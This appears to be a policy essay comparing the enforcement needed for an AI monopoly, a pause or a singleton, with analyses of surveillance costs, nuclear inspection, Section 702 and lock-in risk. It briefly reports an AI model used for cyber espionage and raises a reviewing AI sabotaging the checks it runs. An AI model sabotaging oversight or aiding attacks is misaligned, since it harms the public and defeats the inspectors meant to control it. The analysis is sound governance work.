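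Rulers have also needed soldiers and police, who can join a coup or let one go ahead. Replacing them with loyal AI systems would make the ruler safer but remove a protection for the public, as it would in a seizure of power inside an AI project.

An AI ruler wouldn't age, so it would avoid succession crises, though it's unclear how much difference that would make. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that's right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, and replacing unreliable supporters would do much more to keep a regime in power than making its leader immortal.

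Watching people would also become cheaper. As an extreme case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine one loyal AGI for every person, watching all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, Nvidia chips that together probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion, roughly six times the world's yearly output.

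However, the price of computing has fallen quickly, by between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. At those rates, the cost would take between 11 and 36 years to reach US$140 a person, the price at which Bostrom's freedom tags would cost about 1% of world output. This estimate leaves out the cost of cameras and assumes the trend continues, which it may not, since current hardware is approaching physical limits. On the other hand, a singleton would probably need far less than constant human-level attention, and AGI could make the world much richer.

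Bostrom thinks wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that depends on strong central control. But encryption doesn't hide a message from a camera pointed at the screen, so it would protect people mainly where the authorities can't put cameras.

### An end to races and wars

The best reason to want a singleton is that it could end races that no participant can safely leave. If one authority governed both sides of an AI race, it could slow them down together, and neither would have to guess what the other was doing in secret.

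A singleton could also prevent wars, including those that don't threaten civilization. Bostrom says that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could have saved more than $10 trillion and reduced the danger. For the much longer run, he cites a model by Hanson in which competing colonists waste the resources of space in a race to claim them. Bostrom also thinks a singleton that people created in advance might share the benefits of new technology more fairly than one that emerged when a single state or group got far ahead.

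Creating a singleton could be the most dangerous part, because a country that tried to do it by force while others still had powerful armies could start the war that the singleton was meant to prevent. Ending wars between states also wouldn't end killing by governments. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people between 1936 and 1938, when other states could at least take in refugees.

### Nowhere else to go

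The most serious objection is that a singleton gives the whole world a single point of failure. Suppose there are 200 countries of equal population, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant during a century. On average, a tenth of humanity will end up under tyranny. If a world government has the same 10% chance, the average is still a tenth, but there is now a 10% chance that all of humanity ends up under tyranny.

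With 200 countries whose fortunes are independent, it's practically impossible for all of them to fall, so there is always somebody outside who could help. Under a world government there would be nobody. If the tyrant also had the means to stay in power indefinitely, the risk would build up. At 10% a century, the chance of permanent tyranny would reach 65% after a thousand years. (The 10% is invented, and a good design might make it much smaller.)

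Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. People could compare these societies and move between them, which would help against stagnation and bad policies. This variety would help much less against a bad singleton, which could abolish it at any time.

Another answer is to divide control at the top. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider the possibility that AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI turns into a de facto world government. This possibility makes them more favourable to a project run by several democracies, under an interim agreement that the members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside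 the project would get major benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

They support shared control with a simple model. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of being authoritarian or malevolent, a project with one leader has a 20% chance of an attempt at autocracy. If four leaders would all have to agree, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

That's a large improvement, but it depends on the leaders being independent. In a comment on the essay, Ebenezer Dukakis points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so global politics could effectively merge into one contest. The same movement might then win in several countries at once. If one authoritarian leader made each of the other three 50% likely to be authoritarian too, the chance of all four being authoritarian would rise to 2.5%, about sixteen times as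 high. If the project's rules let three leaders outvote the fourth, the chance of authoritarian leaders controlling it would be about 2.7%, even if the leaders were independent.

The risk also grows over time, because the model covers one set of leaders and a singleton would have many in succession. If all four leaders changed every five years and all had to agree, the chance of having four bad leaders at once would be about 3% over a century and 27% over a thousand years. A fifth country would cut the thousand-year figure to about 6%, provided that whatever corrupted the other four leaders didn't also corrupt the fifth.

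## Which endgame needs the most enforcement, and how does that compare with having none?

Dividing control of a singleton among several countries makes it harder to abuse but doesn't reduce the enforcement it needs, because five governments would have to find the same hidden laboratories as a single president. The table compares this enforcement with what a monopoly and a pause would need.

| | Monopoly | Pause | Singleton |
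|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it watch? | Rival states and its own staff. They are few, but the rivals won't cooperate. | Chip owners and AI researchers. The number grows if small computers become dangerous. | Anyone from a few generals to all 8 billion people, depending on what it forbids. |
| Which hardware does it control? | Other people's AI chips, since its own can keep running. | Nearly all AI chips, because the limit applies to everyone. | Anything that could produce a rival, which probably includes AI chips. |
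| Whom must it be able to coerce? | Nuclear-armed states that never agreed to stop. | Mainly smugglers and smaller states if the great powers agree, or a great power if one doesn't. | Nobody who could win, once it exists. Creating it might take a war. |
| How many violations can it tolerate? | Several, if it only wants to stay ahead. None, if a rival's superintelligence could kill everyone. | Many slightly oversized training runs, but not one superintelligence. | Many ordinary crimes, but no successful rebellion. |
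| How long must it last? | Until nobody can catch up, which may never happen. | Until researchers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades. | Indefinitely, in most versions. |

A monopoly needs the most force, a pause has to control the most hardware, and a singleton's enforcement usually has no end date. Which needs the most enforcement overall depends on how many years of inspections a person would accept to avoid a week of bombing. Most people would probably accept a great many if the bombing might start a war between nuclear powers, which counts heavily against a monopoly.

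A monopoly could need much less enforcement if its rivals were far behind. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security kept other countries from stealing its models. It could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation. They claim this only for the short term, and even that is doubtful, because hundreds of thousands of advanced chips have probably reached China despite the controls.

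### The worst year and the whole bill

The burden also changes over time. An endgame's peak burden is the most enforcement it needs in any one year, and its total burden is the sum over all its years.

To use invented numbers, suppose a pause needs 20 units of enforcement in its first year and 3% more each year as training methods improve, reaching about 85 in its fiftieth year. Suppose a monopoly needs 100 units a year for five years, while it holds off its rivals, and 10 a year after that. The monopoly has the higher peak, but its total after fifty years is 950 units, against about 2,260 for the pause. The pause has the lower total until its 25th year. A pause that ended after ten years would need about 230 units in total, less than half of the 500 that the monopoly needs in its first five years.

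A singleton might take 100 units a year for five years to set up and 5 a year to maintain. Its total after fifty years would be 725, the lowest of the three, but after a thousand years it would be about 5,500.

These totals count an airstrike as equivalent to a large number of inspections, so they can't establish which endgame is worse. They do show that two people can agree on every year's burden and still rank the endgames differently, because one of them adds up fewer years.

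The singleton's low maintenance figure can also understate how much coercion people live under. A government that everyone fears may make few arrests, and its police may go a year without using force, because people know what would happen if they resisted.

### What do inspectors cost?

Inspectorates cost little by the standards of government spending. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, about 39% of the agency's operating budget. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 sites and reached conclusions about 175 states.

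In 2023, the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and a budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions. Staff spent 14,302 days in the field, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals. Total funding came to about €139,000 per site, and fieldwork to about ten days per site. Only some of the staff are inspectors. An undated IAEA brochure gives their number as over 275, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350 in its title.

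A pause that the great powers supported would resemble the IAEA's inspection regime more than any other existing one. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If they were in sites of 10,000 each, there would be about 2,000 sites, and inspecting them would cost about €280 million a year at what the IAEA spends per site.

But ten days a year would be far too little. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency estimates how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb, and checks the shorter routes more often. The agency counts anything up to two years as "near term". A site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's proposed training limit in about three days, so occasional inspections could easily miss the violation.

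Suppose instead that two inspectors had to be at every site day and night. Each site would need about ten inspectors to cover the shifts, or some 20,000 in all, about sixty or seventy times as many as the IAEA has. At €150,000 each, they would cost €3 billion a year. At 2025 H100 prices, the chips would be worth over $600 billion, so even constant inspection would add very little to the price of computing. Smaller sites would raise the cost of inspection, and so would the search for undeclared ones.

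Money is therefore a weak objection to inspecting data centres. The harder problem is that inspectors need permission to enter, as nuclear inspections in Iran recently showed. In January 2026, after the attacks of 2025, the IAEA wrote to Iran that without reports on the damaged nuclear sites and access to them, it couldn't conclude that Iran hadn't diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable, as the IAEA (2026) reported. In February the agency stopped all fieldwork there because of the military conflict. By early June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, according to a statement by the head of the IAEA (2026).

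The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme left inspectors knowing much less about what remained of it. An AI pause that relied on airstrikes to punish cheating could have the same problem. A country that had just lost a data centre would have little reason to show inspectors the others, and its enemies might bomb again because they could no longer check what was left.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller than the IAEA. It has budgeted €33.2 million of its €82.9 million total for verification in 2026, and plans 210 inspections of the chemical industry that year and 241 the next (OPCW 2025). That is only enough to sample the industry, and governments accept that it may miss something. The ban survived even though Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining it in 2013. A loose AI pause, intended to make misuse rarer rather than to prevent every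 dangerous system, could work in much the same way.

Both organizations struggle to fund work that their members say they want. The IAEA's members agreed to hold its budget at the 2025 level with no adjustment for inflation, which cut €51 million from the two-year proposal. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* describes a rising workload and a growing dependence on voluntary contributions for improvements. At the OPCW, 32 countries are behind on their payments. An AI inspectorate would have to keep its funding for decades, and its success would make the danger less visible to the members paying to prevent it.

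### What does it cost to watch people?

Neither inspectorate watches the general public, so a large state's spending on internal security is a better guide to what that would cost. China's governments spent about 1.4 trillion yuan (around $210 billion) on public security in 2021, including ordinary police, courts and prisons. That is roughly a thousand times what the IAEA spends on verification.

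It was also about $150 per person, slightly more than the US$140 that Bostrom assumed for his freedom tags. A rich country could therefore afford the tags if Bostrom's price is right, but it would have to pay for them on top of its existing police.

Spending on that scale doesn't prevent all crime. China has cameras on most city streets, but in November 2024 a man in the city of Zhuhai drove a car into a crowd and killed 35 people. The authorities caught him at once, but they hadn't identified him beforehand among all the other people who had a car and a grievance.

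A singleton that regulated daily life, or had to stop anyone from making a weapon at home, would look like China's internal security system extended to the whole world. One that only prevented wars and rival superintelligences would need something more like an inspectorate backed by an unbeatable army.

Enforcing a monopoly is closer to foreign espionage, because the main targets are other governments. The United States spent about $100 billion on intelligence in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly 500 times the IAEA's verification budget. A monopolist wouldn't need all of that for AI, but it would also need armed forces, and figures for inspectors don't indicate what those forces would cost.

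### What would an unrestricted world have to police?

The enforcement these endgames require is harder to reject because a world with no limits on AI would need enforcement too. Governments would still have to enforce laws against murder and sabotage, including against people who can use any AI that anyone releases.

In the earlier example, 8,000 people want to commit mass murder. Suppose one in a thousand of them can make a deadly pathogen. If the police stop half of those eight, four succeed. If AI tutors raised the share to one in ten, 800 people could make one, and the police would have to stop 99.5% of them to keep the number of successful attacks at four. Even without a law restricting AI, the police would need to know far more about what people are doing.

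AI companies would do some of the monitoring. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The case shows that AI can replace much of the skilled labour an attack used to require, which small groups are short of. It doesn't show that a few amateurs could kill millions, since it is the company's own account and concerns spying by a well-funded group.

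Anthropic caught the attackers because they were using its service and it could see what they asked for. If they had downloaded an equally capable model and run it on their own machines, no company would have been able to notice. The police would have had to find them by watching networks, purchases or people.

For biology, Bostrom suggests measures such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences that would discourage amateur biohacking. These would affect far fewer people than a universal camera network. Like chip controls, they would fail if attackers no longer needed what they restrict, for example if AI showed amateurs how to do without a laboratory.

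An unrestricted world might even end up with harsher enforcement than a pause. A government that had let dangerous models spread couldn't recall them after an attack. It could only go after the people who might use them, while voters were frightened. But if AI never makes mass killing much easier, the unrestricted world avoids the surveillance and coercion of every endgame and loses nothing by it. The case for leaving AI unrestricted therefore depends on a forecast about misuse, and people who say this option has no downside are assuming that AI won't make mass killing much easier.

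### Could better defences replace surveillance?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the world should protect itself mainly by making attacks fail. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls for speeding up technologies that favour defenders and don't require anyone to be in charge, an approach he names "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. Typical examples are cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software with mathematically proven security.

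A defence of this kind can work without identifying the attacker. Suppose each person infected with a new pathogen infects three others on average. If filters, ultraviolet lamps and masks block 70% of infections, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak that started with 100 people would infect about 1,000 in total, which would still be a tragedy, but the authorities could prevent a much larger one without watching 8 billion people.

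The same equipment would do much less against a pathogen that each infected person passed to ten others instead of three. Blocking 70% of those infections would still leave each person infecting three others, as many as with the first pathogen and no defences. The people building the defences have to decide how strong to make them before they know what the attacker will release.

This approach fits Bostrom's framework. He describes vulnerabilities as periods that begin when somebody discovers an easy way to cause devastation and end when protection becomes affordable. Defensive acceleration is an attempt to shorten those periods or prevent them. But he notes that some dangers, possibly including nuclear weapons, may have no protective technology. The world would then be permanently vulnerable to them, and policing would have to continue for as long as they existed.

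Superintelligence is the hardest case for defensive acceleration (d/acc). Air filters and secure software would block particular methods of attack, but a system much cleverer than its opponents could look for others they hadn't prepared for. Anyone who agrees with MIRI that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would end civilization will see d/acc as useful against human criminals but nearly irrelevant to the main threat. People who expect AI to improve more gradually have more reason to trust d/acc, because defenders would have AI systems almost as capable as the attackers'.

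Buterin, the best-known advocate of replacing surveillance with defence, wants part of a pause's machinery in reserve in case defence and legal liability aren't enough. His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could use them to switch off one opponent. Governments would still have to find the chips and fit the controls in advance.

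Defence still reduces the need for enforcement in any endgame, because the police don't have to prevent attacks that a filter or a secure program can stop. With good biological defences, the authorities enforcing a pause could ignore much of what people ask their chatbots. The claim that defence could replace enforcement altogether is weaker, because defenders would have to keep up with every kind of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

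### What would change the order?

If the United States and China both want a pause, it would probably need the least enforcement of the three endgames for its first decade or so. Each government can enforce it at home with its own courts and police, while inspectors and spies check on the other. A monopoly can't rely on a rival's courts and police, and nobody knows how to create a singleton without either a war or far more agreement than a pause needs.

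One country's refusal to consent could reverse this ranking. If China refused, the United States would have to force a nuclear-armed state to stop, as a monopolist would, but it would have given up the advanced AI that a monopolist hopes will make this possible. The pause could then require the highest peak level of enforcement of any endgame. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can help by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. China's participation would still be crucial, though, because it already has many advanced chips and makes some of its own.

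The cost of training dangerous AI matters nearly as much. As long as training takes thousands of chips, a pause can be enforced without intruding on the public. An unrestricted world may then be more intrusive, because surveillance there has to cover everyone who uses AI rather than the few who can make it. If a home computer becomes enough for training, enforcement of the pause has to extend to homes. An unrestricted world might then need less surveillance than the pause, if it had spent the intervening years building defences and those defences worked.

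The ranking also depends on how much damage a single violation can do. If the worst result is that criminals break into banks, occasional OPCW-style checks might be enough, and having no special enforcement may be even better. If one violation could kill everyone, a monopoly can no longer ignore rivals who are far behind, so it loses its main advantage over a pause.

The time until people can safely lift the restriction matters most for a pause, because the burden of a pause tends to grow over time. In the invented example, cutting a fifty-year pause to forty years would shorten it by a fifth but reduce its total burden by a third, because the last ten years would have the heaviest enforcement. A government that wanted a pause with as little surveillance as possible would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on safety research that could end the pause sooner.

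## Can enforcement powers be kept to their purpose and ended on time?

Safety research could shorten a pause only if its enforcers gave up their powers once the research succeeded. Until then, they would also have to use those powers only against dangerous AI. Nobody has enforced an AI pause, so the evidence comes from powers governments took to deal with other dangers.

### A law that expired and kept working

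Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies intercept the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. If a target writes to an American, the message can go into the government's database, and officials can later search for the American by name.

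Those searches cause most of the controversy. More than two dozen advocacy groups claim that officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. The groups are campaigning against the law, but the court that supervises the programme also described the donor search in a ruling the government published in 2023.

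The official totals have since fallen by 94%, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, it tightened the rules and took away most of the FBI's authority to search for evidence of ordinary crimes. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to stricter controls and more cautious staff. The number had already halved before the new rules, but oversight still seems to have worked here.

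However, the totals include only the searches that officials logged. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The ruling was still secret after the government's own September deadline for reviewing it for release. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules, which would mean that at most 74 of the searches logged in 2025 broke them. But neither the audits nor the annual count included searches made with the filters, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

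The 2024 renewal was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it twice, by 10 days and then by 45, because lawmakers couldn't agree on reforms. Some wanted officials to get a court's approval before searching for an American's messages. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported that intelligence officials said this would endanger national security, and that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), argued against requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the law expired.

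The surveillance continued after Section 702 expired because the court had approved another year of it in March. That approval allowed the agencies to continue until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law expired (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of messages collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate.

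In November 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the only way to renew the surveillance law that year was to attach it to a larger bill. Opponents feared it would be attached to the annual defence bill, which would force lawmakers to reject military funding in order to reject the surveillance. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee a separate vote on a power, but it did give critics of this law a regular chance to bargain for limits, including those Congress passed in 2024.

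### Who has to act for a power to continue?

Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later. The president, who holds the emergency powers, can renew an emergency alone. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto that resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019 to preserve the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

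A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date, can work, and it has a better chance if renewal depends on people who don't hold the power themselves. Section 215 of the Patriot Act greatly widened the government's power to demand business records after the attacks of September 2001. Both houses of Congress had to agree to renew it. They failed to do so in March 2020, and the power lapsed, except for investigations that had already begun, and an older, narrower version came back into force.

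### Why have nuclear and chemical inspectors stayed inspectors?

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s without becoming a general intelligence service. Its powers grew after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, when the agency drew up an agreement giving inspectors wider access. But each country could decide whether to sign, and the purpose of inspections stayed the same.

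Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever demanded one. The power has therefore never been abused, but its disuse also suggests that governments may hesitate to use even a legal right against one another.

These organizations have probably stayed within their remit partly because of what they inspect. They measure materials in buildings and have no police of their own, and a record of how much uranium a power station holds wouldn't help a government find a dissident. An agency that only counted AI chips would have the same protection, but if it also interviewed researchers and monitored their computers, those records could help a government silence its critics.

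Even weapons inspections can be used for another purpose. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's government. The inspectors had unusually wide access because Iraq had just lost a war. A country whose data centres an alliance had bombed would be in roughly the same position.

### Does surveillance keep rulers in power?

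Rulers will be more reluctant to give up a power that protects them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition protects rulers in China. They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI for police and other security agencies.

When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies, the security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

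It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials can't control. They tested whether weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where police already had more of the technology.

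An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which suggests that the result didn't come simply from well-run local governments buying more technology. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% range from almost nothing to about half.

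Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. This weakly supports the worry that AI will let rulers depend on fewer people who could refuse an order. The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, and their chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

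Later research used millions of street-view images to locate cameras in Chinese cities and found a similar pattern. Facial recognition was associated with fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. This correlation could partly reflect other differences between cities.

The evidence suggests that surveillance can make protest rarer, and protest is one way people resist a power that has outlasted its purpose. Fewer protests don't necessarily mean a longer-lasting government, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's stability comes mainly from AI. China was also a one-party state before it had facial recognition, so the results may not apply to countries where courts can restrain the police.

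### Splitting the key

Structured transparency is meant to let authorities learn what they need and nothing else. Each party sees only the information it needs for its part of the job, and several independent parties have to consent before anyone sees more. For example, software could record activity on a researcher's work computer and encrypt the recording with a key split between a judge, an inspector and an official from her own country, so that none of them could open it alone. If all three agreed, the inspector might see one relevant hour of the recording and the judge only the reasons for the request.

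Dividing control among several parties, as with a shared remote off-switch for AI chips, works only if the parties are independent and nobody can bypass them. The Section 702 filters let analysts bypass the required approvals. A decryption key split among the parties would be harder to evade, provided every copy of the data was encrypted and nobody kept a complete key for emergencies.

### Reporting only violations

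The automatic code review that Scher favours for declared AI companies could tell inspectors only about possible violations. The inspectors would learn, for example, that a program contained a forbidden training method, but they wouldn't see the company's other work. (Whether checks on chips can protect the users' privacy in a similar way is still unsettled.)

Inspectors would need proof that each review had covered the right code. A developer might also trick the reviewing system, or the system might sabotage the check, since it could itself be the kind of untrustworthy AI the regime is meant to contain.

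For the people under review, the greater danger is that somebody changes the definition of a violation. After a small update, the same software could search for criticism of the government and still report only what its rules define as violations. As partial protection, the authorities could publish a cryptographic hash of the approved rules and set the machine to run only rules that match it. Outsiders could then detect a secret change, as long as they could examine the machine and trust its hardware.

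### Putting rivals in charge

The main attraction of giving rival states joint control is that a Chinese official has little reason to help the FBI silence an American scientist. Officials from a researcher's own country could sit in on her interviews, and Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches. Foreign involvement would make it harder for a government to warn its own secret projects, and the host country's role would limit foreign spying.

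Rivals who share control can also block each other so often that nothing gets done, or they can trade favours. Washington and Beijing might each let the other use inspections against its own troublesome researchers, since both may dislike criticism from their scientists. Shared control would be safer if some of the keys were held by people whom neither government could dismiss.

### What can laws and judges do?

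Section 702 also shows how a legal limit can be widened. The court had approved its use to collect information on foreign governments, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Congress added the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. Congress did this openly and lawfully, and many people would consider it sensible. But the agencies already had the interception system and the companies' cooperation, so adding a purpose was much easier than building a system for it.

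If governments installed monitoring on every large cluster of AI chips, they could easily extend it to detect fraud or copyright infringement. A limit on what the equipment can record is more durable than a limit on what officials may do with the recordings. A register of chip locations, for instance, can't reveal anyone's conversations, even if Congress later changes how officials may use it.

Judges can resist some expansion. In January 2025 the surveillance court turned down a request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government hadn't shown probable cause. In February it rejected the government's first application to collect information on drugs because the court wanted stricter rules for handling Americans' information. It approved the application in April after the government changed the rules.

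But the court can't examine every target of a large programme. ODNI counts 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of the surveillance law that require probable cause, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702, where the court approves subjects and procedures instead of individual targets. The court also depends heavily on the government to report violations. When it objected to the filters, it still approved another year of surveillance. A judge who thinks that stopping a programme would endanger the country may tolerate a lot of misconduct, so a court supervising an AI pause would need penalties short of ending the pause, such as closing one database or barring one agency.

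### When does the power actually end?

The Section 702 case suggests that an expiry clause has to cover every approval made under the law, or the power will continue after the law expires. The clause should also cover equipment. Remote locks left on chips after a pause ended would still create a risk of turnkey totalitarianism. Ending the enforcement powers properly would mean removing or permanently disabling the locks, destroying the keys and deleting the files on researchers.

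A fixed date may also arrive while the danger is just as great. Governments could instead agree in advance to end the pause when a condition is met, such as an independent panel certifying that a method for controlling superintelligence has passed certain tests. A condition suits the pause's purpose better, but somebody has to choose the panel, and nobody yet knows which tests would be good enough. The pause could end too soon if the tests were easy, and would become permanent if they were impossible to pass. MIRI's draft agreement, which has no fixed end date, leaves much of this to later judgement.

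### Easier to stop, easier to escape

Safeguards against misuse also make it harder to act against a real threat. Suppose five independent bodies vote on each use of an enforcement power. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one. (These numbers are invented.)

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a justified request fails |
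|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The figures that make requiring three approvals look like an easy compromise depend on the bodies making their mistakes independently, as with shared control of a singleton. Even 0.9% may be too high if one missed laboratory could kill everyone.

The same conflict affects the decision to end the whole regime. If any member can switch it off, a member that wants to cheat can switch it off first. Making the regime impossible to switch off makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder to correct a mistaken rule or remove an abusive enforcer.

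### If Washington and Beijing both have to agree

Suppose a pause lasts one year at a time and continues only if the United States and China both renew it. If each government has a 10% chance of refusing in any year, the chance that both renew is 81%. The pause needs nine renewals to last ten years, so it has about a 15% chance of lasting that long. To raise that to 90%, each government's chance of refusing in any year would have to be no more than about 1 in 170.

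Now suppose the pause continues until both governments agree to end it. In its tenth year, researchers find a convincing way to build superintelligence safely, and each government then has an independent 50% chance of agreeing in any given year. The chance that both agree in a given year is 25%, so the average wait is four years. But if one government has found the monitoring useful against its critics and has only a 5% chance of agreeing each year, the average wait is forty years, and there is a 60% chance that the pause will still be in force twenty years after the discovery.

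If renewing the pause requires signatures from both the US and China, the government that cares less about the pause can demand concessions on tariffs or Taiwan in return for signing. The government that wants the pause to continue has the same leverage if ending it requires both signatures. In practice either government could also walk out, but smaller countries might have to stay under the ban until both agreed to release them.

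Longer terms would make the pause more likely to last. With a five-year term, it would need only one renewal to reach ten years. If each government were still 10% likely to refuse, the chance of reaching ten years would rise to 81%. But a bad pause could last almost five years before either government could end it.

Anyone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everybody will want ending the pause to require both governments' agreement. Ending it a year too early could be fatal, while ending it a year late would lose a year of the benefits of better AI. This argument is strong while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. But it can justify one more year every year, so it needs a threshold for how much doubt justifies continuing the pause.

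The two governments could also set different expiry rules for different powers. Chip registration could continue until both agreed to end it, while the powers to interview researchers and read people's prompts could lapse each year unless both renewed them. Either government could then stop the most intrusive surveillance without ending the controls on hardware. A lapse would leave a gap in enforcement of the research ban, during which somebody might publish a better training method.

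## Is the enforcement machinery the main route to lock-in?

If governments never give up the powers they use to enforce an AI endgame, somebody may eventually use them to rule permanently. Some critics of AI restrictions consider this a bigger danger than AI itself. The strongest version of their thesis is that this enforcement machinery is the most likely way for humanity to become permanently stuck with a bad order.

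The view that enforcement machinery is the main route to a bad lock-in rests on three claims: that the machinery makes one possible, that it makes one likely, and that it is more likely to cause one than anything else is. The first is hard to deny, since whoever directs a permanent enforcer already has much of what a permanent ruler needs. The second is harder to support, because many democracies have armies that could overthrow them, and few of those armies try. Proponents have to explain why the people in charge would abuse the machinery and why nobody could stop them. For the third claim, they also have to estimate how likely a bad lock-in would be without the machinery.

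### From inspectors to a permanent ruler

For enforcement machinery to lead to lock-in, governments would first have to build the capacity to monitor and coerce. A tyrant or a corrupt agency would then have to capture that capacity, block escape and opposition, and find a way to make the new order last. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent this kind of lock-in, and the opportunities to do so differ between endgames.

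| Step | Monopoly | Pause | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build the capacity | Hard to avoid, since the owner needs spies, weapons and the best AI | Monitor chips, and leave researchers and users alone | Keep the list of forbidden acts short |
| Somebody captures it | Give auditors and several institutions access to the AI | Let rival governments hold separate keys | Divide control among several countries |
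| Escape and opposition close | Leave other countries able to defend themselves | Keep countries independent, with their own armies | Hard to avoid, since no outside power remains |
| The ruler makes it last | Hard to avoid, since he has advanced AI | Deny him AI that could replace his supporters | Let voters change the rules, and make the enforcer obey them |

A pause has its greatest advantage at the last step. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could last for millions of years, but the argument depends on AGI, which a working pause would keep from everyone. A tyrant who captured the pause would control the inspectors, the files on researchers and the chips. But like earlier tyrants, he would still depend on soldiers and officials who could turn against him.

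He could escape that dependence by breaking the ban himself, since he would know where the chips were and could tell the inspectors to look elsewhere. That would turn the pause into a monopoly. He might also manage without AGI for a long time, because AI that stays legal under a pause can already recognize faces and read messages.

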